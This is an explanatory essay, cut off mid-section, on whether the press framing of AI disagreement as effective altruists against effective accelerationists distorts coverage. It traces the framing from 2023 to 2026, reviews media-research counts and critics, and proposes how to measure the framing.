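# Effective altruists against effective accelerationists: does this media framing distort coverage of AI and shape the field?

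## What are effective altruism, effective accelerationism and media framing?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement funds and carries out work to reduce risks from artificial intelligence. Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is an online movement, first recorded in 2022, whose followers want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, with little regulation. Since 2023, many journalists and commentators have presented disagreement over AI as a contest between the two movements. Others write of "doomers", a usually hostile name for people who stress catastrophic risk, and "accelerationists". Critics say this two-camp framing misrepresents the disagreement, and some suspect it also harms readers and people who work on AI.

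### Effective altruism

EA took shape in Oxford around 2009, out of an argument about charity. In a 1972 essay, the philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people think they would have to wade in, even if it ruined a good suit. Singer argued that we have the same duty to distant children who are dying of poverty and whom a donation could save. Toby Ord, a younger philosopher, calculated what his own giving could achieve. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, Ord estimated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24. A professor who kept living like a student could therefore cure around 42,000 people by giving away roughly £1 million over a career. In November 2009, Ord and two colleagues, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise a large share of their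 income to cost-effective charities. Within a year, 64 people had joined and pledged $21 million between them.

The name "effective altruism" came two years later, in December 2011, when a small group voted on what to call a new umbrella organisation. The society and a sister project that gave career advice needed the organisation so that they could pay staff. The group considered words including "hardcore", "rational", "optimal", "do-gooder" and "utilitarian", and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". The founders expected the public to hardly notice the name of a legal entity, but it caught on.

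Effective altruism drew on the "rationality community" as well as charity. This was a circle of bloggers and readers around sites such as LessWrong, some of whom already worried that a very capable AI might pursue goals its makers never intended. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks, connected that worry to doing good. If people count equally whenever they live, and humanity might last for a very long time, then most of the people whose lives are at stake have not been born yet.

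*Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than developing technology quickly. Each year of delay in developing technology and settling space means that an enormous number of possible people never live. But if the future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses only a billionth of its value, while one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth. It would therefore be worth waiting up to ten million years (0.01 × 1,000,000,000) to remove a single percentage point of risk. This argument rests on two contentious assumptions, that possible people count as Bostrom counts them and that someone can actually reduce the risk. Many people who now fear AI don't rely on it, because if they expect dangerous systems within ten years, the danger to people alive today is reason enough for caution.

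Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and funding both turned many members towards AI. From about 2014, Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder (now Coefficient Giving), increasingly paid for work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of human prospects. Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, writes in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that most of the movement's leading figures and grantmakers have shifted towards longtermist issues, but that many members are not that interested in them.

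Survey figures support both parts of that description. In 2014, when 813 members could name as many causes as they liked, 71% supported work on global poverty and 54% supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk". Ten years later AI risk had drawn level with global health, with about 70% of some 1,850 respondents rating each a top or near-top priority. Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave about 37% to people alive now, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. The most engaged respondents leaned further towards AI, giving 39% to longtermist causes compared with 30% among the less engaged.

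The money follows a similar pattern. The EA Forum account puts longtermism and existential risk at 34.3% of EA funding in 2022. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* roughly estimates that, in 2025, about half of the money moved went to global health, 30% to global catastrophic risks (pandemics as well as AI), 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. The two sources may not cover the same pool of money, so they do not establish a trend. In both, though, most of the money goes to causes other than AI, which anyone who takes "effective altruist" to mean "person who fears AI" would miss. The movement is also small. A 2019 estimate put it at between 4,700 and 10,000 people, but that was well before the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major EA donor, made the name widely known.

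### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc). Nadia Asparouhova quotes the announcement in *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, and notes that several people replied by asking what e/acc was. The movement's earliest known text is a newsletter from the same month by four pseudonymous authors, including Jezos. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name combines effective altruism with accelerationism, an older idea associated mainly with the British philosopher Nick Land. Land saw capitalism as a force with its own momentum that would remake society if it sped up.

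The founders set out their beliefs that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from physics. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter with an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy, and that life may have begun in this way. The founders extend this idea to the whole universe, claiming that futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy are exponentially more likely. They see evolution as a special case of this tendency, and intelligence as a faster one, since it lets a creature spot new resources. They describe firms and states as "meta-organisms" that also compete for resources, and capitalism, which moves resources to the firms and states that are useful, as a kind of intelligence. They believe that speeding all this up follows the "will of the universe".

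Their case against regulation borrows from biology. According to R. A. Fisher's theorem of natural selection, a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members, and selection has no effect when all members are equally fit. The founders argue that regulation slows progress by suppressing variance. They also argue that regulators rely on models far too simple for a chaotic system, and that it would be better to discover through markets what a new technology is good for.

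This argument has gaps. Even if every step held, the physics would show only what is likely to happen, not what people should want. A reader commenting on the post illustrated this with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return its nutrients to the ecosystem. Fisher's theorem concerns inherited differences, and "fitness" in it means reproductive success, not welfare. It is also unclear why a tendency of the universe should need a movement to promote it.

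The founders are relaxed about the danger that worries longtermists. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so in their view non-biological minds could carry on civilisation. They expect conscious intelligences to outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones, but offer no evidence beyond their thermodynamic argument.

The same post contrasts e/acc with "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that could match people at most mental tasks). The opposition between EA and e/acc therefore came from the accelerationists, who put it in their name and their 2022 tenets, and not from journalists. But the accelerationists wrote "factions", and the shorthand "EA against e/acc" omits that qualification.

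The cause gained a far more powerful advocate on 16 October 2023, when Marc Andreessen (2023) made an economic case for it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, growth must come from technology, directed by free markets. Andreessen also argues that AI could prevent deaths from causes as different as car crashes and pandemics, so any slowing of AI would lead to preventable deaths, which the manifesto calls "a form of murder". Andreessen counts the lives that AI might save but not the lives it might end, which come first in Bostrom's calculation. Andreessen also has a stake in the answer, as co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies.

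The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", and Beff Jezos is the first name on it. But a major difference between the two texts is that Andreessen insists that the machines work for us and calls the whole process "pro-human", while the founders of e/acc are ready to contemplate successors to humanity. Andreessen's opponents are also a broader group. He describes a "mass demoralization campaign" conducted under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Most people who work under those headings have no connection with EA.

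### Frames, games, balance and amplification

The day after the manifesto appeared, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) said that debates about AI safety "often cleave into two sides": people who want to pause or tightly restrict AI, and optimists who oppose limits. Media researchers have terms for the effects of this kind of description.

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the most widely used definition of a frame in 1993. A writer frames a subject by selecting some parts of it and making them prominent, in a way that favours a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what should follow. Axios sorted people by how much they would restrict AI, which made restriction the issue that divided them and made other questions less prominent, such as who profits from AI or whom it already harms. Every report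 has some frame, and a writer can build one entirely from true statements. A report can also include views that fall outside its frame, as Axios did when it mentioned a "separate camp" of critics, many of them academics, who dismissed both sides as "AI hype".

A game frame presents a policy dispute as a contest, with players, tactics, winners and losers, and gives little space to each side's reasons. For example, an article about a bill on AI safety tests would use a game frame if it reported which lobby was ahead in the vote count but never described the tests.

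False balance means giving two positions equal weight when they have unequal evidence or expert support. A broadcaster would do this by inviting one guest who wants no rules for AI and one who wants some, if a survey had found that nearly all experts agreed with one of them. Most research on false balance examines coverage of climate change, where scientists agree on the central facts and researchers can measure coverage against that agreement. Experts disagree about a good deal on AI, so a researcher has to find out how their opinions divide before calling coverage falsely balanced.

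Amplification is an increase in a group's reach or influence caused by coverage of it, even critical coverage. If a newspaper mocked an anonymous accelerationist account and the account gained 50,000 followers who would not otherwise have heard of it, that would be amplification. Readers can't detect amplification from the article alone, because that requires comparing what happened after it was published with what would have happened without it.

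### Three claims to test

Critics of the two-camp framing often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that it misdescribes the debate, that it misleads audiences, and, most ambitiously, that it changes the debate itself.

Molly White's essay *Effective obfuscation*, in Citation Needed, was prompted by the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. White argues that treating the debate over AI as a face-off between EA and e/acc is a "trap" that misdescribes it, and that there are "far more than two sides". She says both movements assume that AGI is close, which crowds out attention to the harms AI is doing now. She points to researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who work in AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. She adds that the vast majority of people who care about responsible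 AI are not effective altruists. That may well be right, but the essay gives no count, and a few prominent exceptions would not show that the framing is misleading, because any short summary leaves somebody out.

Surveys would provide better evidence. They could show whether researchers' opinions cluster at two ends of one scale, whether people who worry about extinction worry less about discrimination, as a contest between camps would suggest, and whether people who bear the labels hold the beliefs associated with them. If opinion formed two clusters, the charge that the framing distorts coverage would fail. The charge would also weaken if the small number of people who run AI companies and write AI laws were split into two camps, even if the wider field was not.

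Experiments could test whether the framing misleads audiences. Researchers could randomly assign readers to one of two stories containing the same facts, one presenting two camps and the other a range of positions, and then ask them how they think experts divide. If readers of the two-camp story gave answers further from what expert surveys show, the framing would have misled them. It might also make readers more cynical or more hostile to one side, which would be a real effect but not a mistake about the facts. Much of the existing work of this kind concerns climate change and party politics, and its results may not apply to AI, where experts are less united and many readers have no party line to follow. The framing's overall effect also depends on how many people encounter it.

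The claim that coverage changes the debate is the hardest to establish. Signs of it would include an organisation that drops the EA label and gives press treatment as the reason, a funder who avoids a topic because of who it would appear to be associated with, or an official whose wording can be traced to news reports. Each could have other explanations. The fall of FTX damaged EA however reporters described it, accelerationists were attacking EA before most reporters had heard of accelerationism, and US officials' attacks on EA in 2026 could reflect business or political rivalries that journalists merely reported. Nobody can observe the same years without the coverage, so the evidence is mostly timing and testimony, and deserves less confidence than a good survey or experiment.

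The claims can also interfere with one another. If people respond to the coverage by choosing sides, a description that was wrong in 2023 may have become more accurate by 2026. A 2026 survey would then support a framing that had helped produce the survey's results. The date of each survey therefore matters almost as much as its findings.

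## How did AI disagreement come to be reported as a contest between two camps, and how common is this?

The two-camp framing took hold in about eight months. In the spring of 2023, the first guides to the AI debate divided it into four or five parts and included no term for accelerationists. Profiles of e/acc began to appear in July. In November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and within days several outlets explained the crisis as a clash between people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to speed it up. It is much harder to say how common the framing has been since then, because researchers who study AI news have mostly counted other things.

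### Spring 2023: more than two factions

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Elon Musk signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went further, arguing in Time that AI development should stop worldwide and that the ban should be enforced, if necessary, by airstrikes on data centres.

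Reporters did not yet treat disagreement about AI as a fight between two camps. In Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (31 March 2023), two reporters wrote that the message that AI is dangerous "can't be lumped into one category" and split it into five: killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. They also mentioned researchers who wanted to move ahead as fast as possible, but had no label for them.

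One of the two reporters argued that the most extreme warnings came from a small, well-funded group, many of them effective altruists, and that harms such as deepfake pornography and the poor working conditions of data labellers had received little attention as a result. If that article described a contest at all, it was between effective altruists and people worried about what AI was already doing. Accelerationists replaced the second group only in later coverage.

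The Washington Post followed in April with a guide to four factions, which ITPro Today reprinted as *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023). The guide summarized each faction's argument, listed its backers and estimated its influence. People in "AI safety" wanted systems that follow their programmers' intentions, and many had ties to EA. "AGI believers", at labs such as OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, were excited about building software as capable as a human, though the Post added that they also cared about safety. "Doomers" around Yudkowsky had concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out human life. "AI ethicists" such as Timnit Gebru had warned for years about biased outputs and synthetic media, and many of them thought that talk of apocalypse helped companies sell their products.

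The Post separated doomers from the wider field of AI safety and treated the ethicists as a full faction. Much of the later coverage lost both distinctions. The Post also called the groups "fairly fluid", and MIRI's funding supports that. MIRI received $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel in its early years and about $14.8 million from Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020. Thiel later distanced himself from MIRI's views, and by 2026 the news agency AFP was describing the accelerationists as personally and philosophically aligned with him.

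### E/acc as a curiosity

The Wikipedia entry *Effective accelerationism* cites a Business Insider article by Hasan Chowdhury, dated 28 July 2023, as evidence that e/acc had reached the mainstream, though the article's headline called it an "obscure theory". FutureParty, a newsletter, repeated Insider's definition of e/acc as the view that technology, innovation and capitalism "should be harnessed to drive rapid social change". On 7 September, The Irish Times (2023) wrote of "the latest obscure philosophy" and reported that the tag "e/acc" had begun appearing in X profiles, including those of Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The Information published a profile in October.

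These articles were about an odd new movement and the famous people who had joined it. Writers who wanted to describe the whole debate still found more than two sides. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a September 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, divides people into those who fear risks in the far future, those alarmed by present-day chatbots and deepfakes, and those who care about revenue or national security. In its account, people who want speed are motivated by money or by staying ahead of a rival country, not by e/acc's ideas about physics.

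The day after Andreessen's manifesto came out in October, Fortune (2023) called it an "effective-accelerationist manifesto" without mentioning his differences with the founders of e/acc. Axios published its own description of the debate as two-sided on the same day. The manifesto and its coverage meant that, a month before the OpenAI crisis, journalists already had a name for the people who wanted faster AI development, a billionaire to quote on their behalf and a way to present the debate as having two sides.

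### November 2023: the OpenAI crisis

The board removed Altman on Friday 17 November, accusing him of being less than candid with it but not saying about what. More than 700 employees threatened to leave. Within days Altman was back, and three of the board members who had voted to remove him were gone. Journalists had a major story but no official explanation, so they reported it as an ideological split.

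By Sunday 19 November, Fortune (2023) was describing an "accelerationist vs. doomer" tension "embedded into OpenAI's structure", because a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity controlled a company that had to make money. As part of its evidence, Fortune cited Andreessen's Saturday afternoon post, "E/acc!". It rightly took the post to confirm that Andreessen saw the dispute at OpenAI as accelerationists against doomers. But the post is much weaker evidence of how the board saw it, and Andreessen was an advocate for one of the two sides.

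The Australian business publication Capital Brief stated the pairing most bluntly that week, describing an ideological split between effective altruism and "effective acceleration" in *I love you all (except for you)*. Its main example was Helen Toner, an OpenAI board member whom it called an advocate of effective altruism. It relied on reports in The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had clashed with Toner over an academic paper of hers. Altman reportedly thought that the paper criticised OpenAI and was too generous to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. A dispute like this between a chief executive and a director can be explained without reference to e/acc.

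The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* gave the most detailed version. It divided the field into "doomers", who believe that unchecked AI is an existential risk and want stricter rules, and "boomers", who play down that fear and stress progress. It said many doomers were "influenced by" EA, but tied boomers more closely to effective accelerationism (e/acc), which it said they "espouse". It named Andreessen as the boomers' leader and listed others who "appear to sympathise": Yann LeCun of Meta, Andrew Ng, and the start-ups Hugging Face and Mistral AI. All of these had argued for less restrictive regulation, a position that does not require accepting e/acc's ideas about entropy or the will of the universe.

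The Economist then added a commercial division to the philosophical one. It wrote that doomers were well-funded early movers with proprietary models, while boomers were more often smaller firms that were catching up and preferred open-source software, which anyone can inspect and adapt. This helps explain who gains from regulation, but it gives "doomer" a second meaning. As the early leader with a proprietary model, OpenAI counts as a doomer, and so does Altman, the chief executive whom its board had supposedly sacked for going too fast. The Economist acknowledged some of these difficulties, writing that Altman seemed to sympathise with both groups, that Microsoft was worried about safety but "not as doomery", and that Meta and Apple did not fit neatly on either side. It did not mention people who work on discrimination or surveillance.

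Mathew Ingram took a similar approach in *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review on 30 November 2023. He saw, "broadly, two schools of thought" about the dangers of AI research. In the first he put Toner, many effective altruists and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google to speak about the danger. Ingram described LeCun as the leader of the second, whose members "are often called 'accelerationists'". In the same fortnight, LeCun appeared in one magazine as a probable sympathiser of the boomers and in another as the leader of the accelerationists, in both cases because he had said that fears of catastrophe were overstated.

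Both articles also used the game frame. Ingram concluded that those in favour of accelerating research "appear to have won the day", because Toner and her ally Ilya Sutskever had lost their board seats. The Economist ended on who "comes away with the spoils". But both articles also covered the substance of the disagreement. Ingram explained the critics' worry about regulatory capture, in which large companies help write rules that keep smaller ones out, and The Economist set out the arguments about open-source models in some detail.

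The labels varied a good deal across these four reports. CJR never used the phrase "effective accelerationism", and Fortune's main pair was "accelerationist" and "doomer". But all four used a single scale that ran from slow to fast. Someone who objects that AI systems treat some groups unfairly has no obvious place on that scale.

### December 2023 to March 2024: the movement gets its profiles

According to Molly White in Citation Needed, the phrase "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) began to enter the mainstream with the OpenAI crisis, and coverage over the next few weeks supports her account. Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (2023) appeared on 1 December and named the person behind e/acc's best-known account. It opens with a list of admirers. Andreessen had called Jezos a patron saint, Tan had called him "brother", Altman had joked with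 him on Twitter and Musk had praised his memes. Forbes reported that "several dozen" other prominent people in Silicon Valley had begun to align themselves with the movement.

Kevin Roose of The New York Times followed on 10 December. In his article, reprinted by DT Next as *The Automation Race*, he is unusually frank about how he decided that e/acc was news. He first dismissed it as a "fringe novelty", the work of people "turning warmed-over Ayn Rand into edgy memes". He changed his mind when Andreessen and others like him began joining the movement's audio chats and declaring that they believed in it too. Roose defined e/acc as the belief that AI should move as fast as possible, with "no guardrails or gatekeepers", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI* (2023).

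Neither article justified its coverage by the number of members. That is defensible, because a few rich and powerful followers can matter more than many ordinary ones, but it leaves readers unable to tell how big the movement is. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who had hoped to find allies in e/acc, told The Independent early in 2024 that it was "not a movement in the way I thought it was", with no conferences, meetings or foundations that he could find. Roose did report some offline gatherings. Either way, e/acc had nothing like EA's charities, career advisers and professional grantmakers, and readers would not learn this from an article that sets the two side by side.

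By then the idea of a split had become a stock description. On 30 December Business Insider called e/acc an ideology that "has Silicon Valley split" over regulation, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Effective X*. A week later Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) presented the movement's mission as a fight against those who slow technology down. Some coverage was friendly. The New Atlantis introduced its long essay on accelerationism by calling it an "overdue corrective" to years of gloom. In March 2024 The New Yorker titled Andrew Marantz's article on people who fear AI "O.K., Doomer", so the hostile name for one side was by then familiar enough to use in a pun.

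A column in Prospect from early 2024 does not count the third view as a faction. It opens with "two rival schools of thought", the doomers and the accelerationists, and says that OpenAI's board had included a number of doomers. It then groups both schools within a larger family of ideologies that Gebru and Émile Torres had named and criticised. The harms that concern its author, such as biased systems in criminal justice and welfare, and training data drawn mostly from rich countries, appear only in the last third. The Post's guide a year earlier had presented people with those concerns as a faction with named members, but the column presents the concerns as the columnist's own opinion and as an alternative to the debate between the two schools.

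### Two guides from September 2026

The labels have lasted better than the movements they came from. AFP published a guide to "the AI wars" in September 2026, and the South African broadcaster eNCA carried it on 15 September as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). AFP wrote that the debate had "hardened into warring camps -- and a cautious middle", but did not mention effective altruism or effective accelerationism by name.

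The doomers in AFP's account are Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Hinton, his fellow computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Yudkowsky, and Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute. AFP describes the accelerationists as "diametrically opposed" to them and names Andreessen, Tan and David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, as representatives. It also puts Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, and, once again, LeCun in this group. It places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a cautious middle.

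AFP attributes the middle position to large companies' usual reluctance to back the losing side in politics, so it lies between the two camps and doesn't really represent a different set of concerns. In the April 2023 guide, by contrast, the ethicists were a faction because they thought the others were arguing about the wrong thing. AFP includes no such group. The closest it comes is a mention of data centres "meeting opposition across the United States", but it doesn't say who the opponents are or what they object to.

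The first camp also includes people who want quite different things. Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide shutdown, while Amodei runs one of the companies building the most advanced systems. AFP acknowledges this and reports that critics call Amodei's stance hypocritical. But Amodei may not be a doomer in the same sense as Yudkowsky, and the word "doomers" obscures that possibility. The Post's distinction between doomers and AI safety would have allowed for it.

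NPR's guide of the same month says instead that the debate is not between two sides. Since two large news organisations described the same argument so differently, the two-camp framing in 2026 was an editorial choice.

### What researchers have counted

A dozen or so articles, picked because they are well known or easy to find, can show how a framing developed but not how often it occurs. Measuring that requires a count across a large sample. Several teams have done such counts for AI news, and their results bear indirectly on the question.

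The most detailed count covers the year around the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) gathered articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India, published in the six months before and after the launch. After removing duplicates and irrelevant pages, they had 5,846 articles containing 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. Software labelled the "semantic frames" in each sentence. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word calls up, together with the roles in it, and is narrower than a frame in Entman's sense. For example, the word "warning" in "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" calls up a Warning frame, in which the artists are the speaker and the images are the topic.

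Coverage grew from an average of 132 articles a month to 842. Frames to do with making statements and with leadership became more common, which Ryazanov and colleagues read as a sign that experts, executives and politicians were playing a bigger part. Danger became more prominent as well:

| Measure | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
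| Danger-related frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Sampled danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger (two coders) | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |
| Sampled danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI (two coders) | 13% and 16% | 28% and 30.5% |

The last two rows come from 400 sentences that two people coded by hand, 200 from each period. All 400 contained a danger-related frame, so the figures do not mean that two-thirds of all sentences about AI were alarming. The Warning frame's share changed most, roughly tripling. The share of articles that mentioned danger rose by only seven percentage points, but their number rose from about 300 to about 2,260 because there were so many more articles overall. A regular reader would have seen far more talk of danger even if journalists had not changed their habits.

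Much of that talk had nothing to do with extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift largely to specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams, and partly to worry about unspecified "AI risks". Their data end on 31 May 2023, two months before Business Insider's profile of e/acc, and exclude sites that require a subscription, including The New York Times. They could not have found the pairing of EA and e/acc, because it barely existed yet and much of it would later appear in the kind of outlets they excluded.

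Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024) include effective accelerationism among four narratives in AI coverage in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*. The existential risk narrative is that future systems could escape human control, with extinction as the worst outcome. The effective accelerationist narrative is that AI should develop rapidly because its benefits far outweigh its risks, and that the existential risk is zero or close to it. The "real, immediate societal risks" narrative concerns deepfake pornography, unequal access and environmental damage, and treats existential risk as a distraction. The "balanced risks" narrative is that governments should deal with both kinds of risk together.

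This scheme includes the two positions that a slow-to-fast scale leaves out, but its accelerationist category is broader than the movement. LeCun would fit it because he thinks the danger is overblown, while the founders of e/acc, who can contemplate machines succeeding humanity, fit it less comfortably. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary of this work by the Berlin university where one of the five authors teaches, reports that 46% of articles on generative AI were negative and that positive coverage had declined. The 46% measures tone, so it does not separate articles that are negative because of fears of extinction from those that are negative because a chatbot gave somebody bad medical advice.

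A larger study suggests that speed is only one of the things people argue about. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, ran a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three main debates: how AI is made (by designing rules from the top down, or by letting abilities emerge from enormous computing power), what it is (a tool, or something more like a mind), and how to use it, where the chief question was whether to slow down or speed up. Journalists therefore did not invent the question of speed behind the two-camp framing. Anthis and colleagues add that people tend to fall back on familiar frames, which makes more nuanced positions harder to promote.

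Most of this evidence is in English, and the mood may be partly local. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares news stories from different regions by inferring each story's moral, meaning why somebody thought it worth telling. North American stories about AI stressed caution more strongly than innovation or collaboration, and the study warns against mistaking this for a global consensus. Nearly all the named players in the contest between doomers and accelerationists work in North America, so readers in São Paulo or Delhi may learn little from it about how people there disagree.

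Studies of AI coverage have found that it relied on a small number of experts and reporters. Ryazanov and colleagues describe a study of 30 years of US and British coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Women made up 6% of the experts in that sample, and people from industry had an advantage over academics. Another team found that one journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles in four outlets. Both studies predate the two-camp framing, so they can't show its effect, but they help explain how a few names could come to stand for a whole field. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) reviews similar results from elsewhere. Industry led the discussion in six mainstream British outlets, and Canadian reporters often turned to experts who supported AI, which made the subject look less controversial than it was.

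### The complaint from the other direction

White objects that EA and e/acc get too much attention, but Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, thinks EA gets too little. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she argues that journalists offer readers a false choice between utopia and apocalypse, lean heavily towards apocalypse, and rarely mention that the warnings come from two overlapping movements, EA and the rationality community. In her view, money from three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, is responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk. Reporters who quote a warning should say who is giving it, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

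Weiss-Blatt argues that the media cover AI this way because fear attracts readers. A writer at The Guardian said his piece on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. She also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% concerned positive uses of AI.

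The evidence partly supports this. Coverage did become more negative after ChatGPT, whereas most studies of earlier years had found it positive overall. But the other 87% of those British headlines need not have been about extinction, and in the large sample from 2022 and 2023, fraud contributed more to the change than doom did. The readership figures come from articles that did exceptionally well, so they show why an editor might want such pieces but not how many editors ran them.

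Weiss-Blatt's claim about missing context is also plausible, though she gives examples and no count. Semafor and The Washington Post both described EA's role and its donors within weeks of the pause letter, but in articles about the factions. She may still be right about ordinary news stories that briefly quote a warning, and White may be right about long explanatory pieces. Their complaints sound contradictory but may describe different kinds of article.

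Weiss-Blatt's advice is somewhat inconsistent. She asks journalists to "break the binary", but she also writes that the optimists build while the "doomsayers" try to stop them "by any means necessary", which describes two camps and favours one. She asks who funds the people who warn about AI, but says much less about who funds those who reassure. If reporters labelled every warning with its links to EA, more readers would see concern about AI as belonging to one movement, even when the person raising it has no connection to that movement.

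### How someone could count the pairing

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often news reports set EA against e/acc, or doomers against accelerationists, though one would not be especially difficult to produce. Claims that the framing is everywhere, or that critics exaggerate how common it is, therefore rest on impressions.

A researcher would start with a collection of AI articles from 2022 onwards, including those from subscription publications, because The Economist, The New York Times and The New Yorker all contributed to the story. Searching for the labels would find candidates, but it would need care, since "EA" is also a video game company and "boomers" usually means people born after the Second World War. Searches would also miss some articles, such as AFP's 2026 guide, which clearly uses the framing but would not appear in a search for "effective altruism". Two people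 would read each candidate and record, as separate items, whether it presents the disagreement as having two sides, what it calls them, whether it mentions anyone who fits neither, and how far down that person appears.

The researcher should also check how far the two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of articles on which the readers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance agreement matters when the thing being counted is rare. If each reader marked 5% of articles as two-camp stories at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²), almost always because both had said no, but their kappa would be zero.

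A rarer framing also requires a larger sample. If 5% of AI articles used the framing, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 of them, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. If only 0.5% did, the sample would contain about five, too few to show monthly trends or differences between newspapers.

How common the framing is depends heavily on which articles are counted. It is probably rare across all AI news, most of which is about products, share prices, schools and jobs. It could be very common among articles that try to explain why people disagree about AI. Measuring both would show how often an ordinary reader encounters the framing and how often someone looking for an explanation of the disagreement does.

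Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 complete or near-complete duplicates from the 15,539 pages they first collected. That is right for a study of what journalists write, but a study of what people read should count reprints, because they reach readers who may never see the original publication. The Post's guide ran on a site for IT professionals, Roose's article in an Indian newspaper, The Economist's in an Australian one and AFP's on a South African broadcaster's website. For some readers, a reprint may have been the only account of the dispute they came across.

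## Does the framing describe a real contest?

The best argument for the two-camp framing is that decisions about AI eventually divide people with many different opinions into two sides. A legislature must pass a bill or reject it, and a board must keep its chief executive or dismiss him, so a journalist who reports two sides of such a decision has not invented them.

Some participants see it the same way. According to AFP's September 2026 guide, which eNCA carried, accelerationists believe they are fighting a well-financed doomsday "cult", and accuse it of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Both sides now fund election campaigns. A few companies build nearly all the most advanced systems, so a split among their leaders would matter a lot.

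These points support the claim that disputes over AI sometimes have two sides. Writers who use the "EA against e/acc" framing go further and claim that the two movements are those sides. If they are right, knowing who belongs to which movement, and what its members believe, should help explain what people did. The firing of Sam Altman and the 2026 US elections are fairly good tests of this because they left behind sworn testimony and financial filings as well as press coverage.

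### Why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

The board that removed Altman on 17 November 2023 had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written three days after the firing, noted that Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement.

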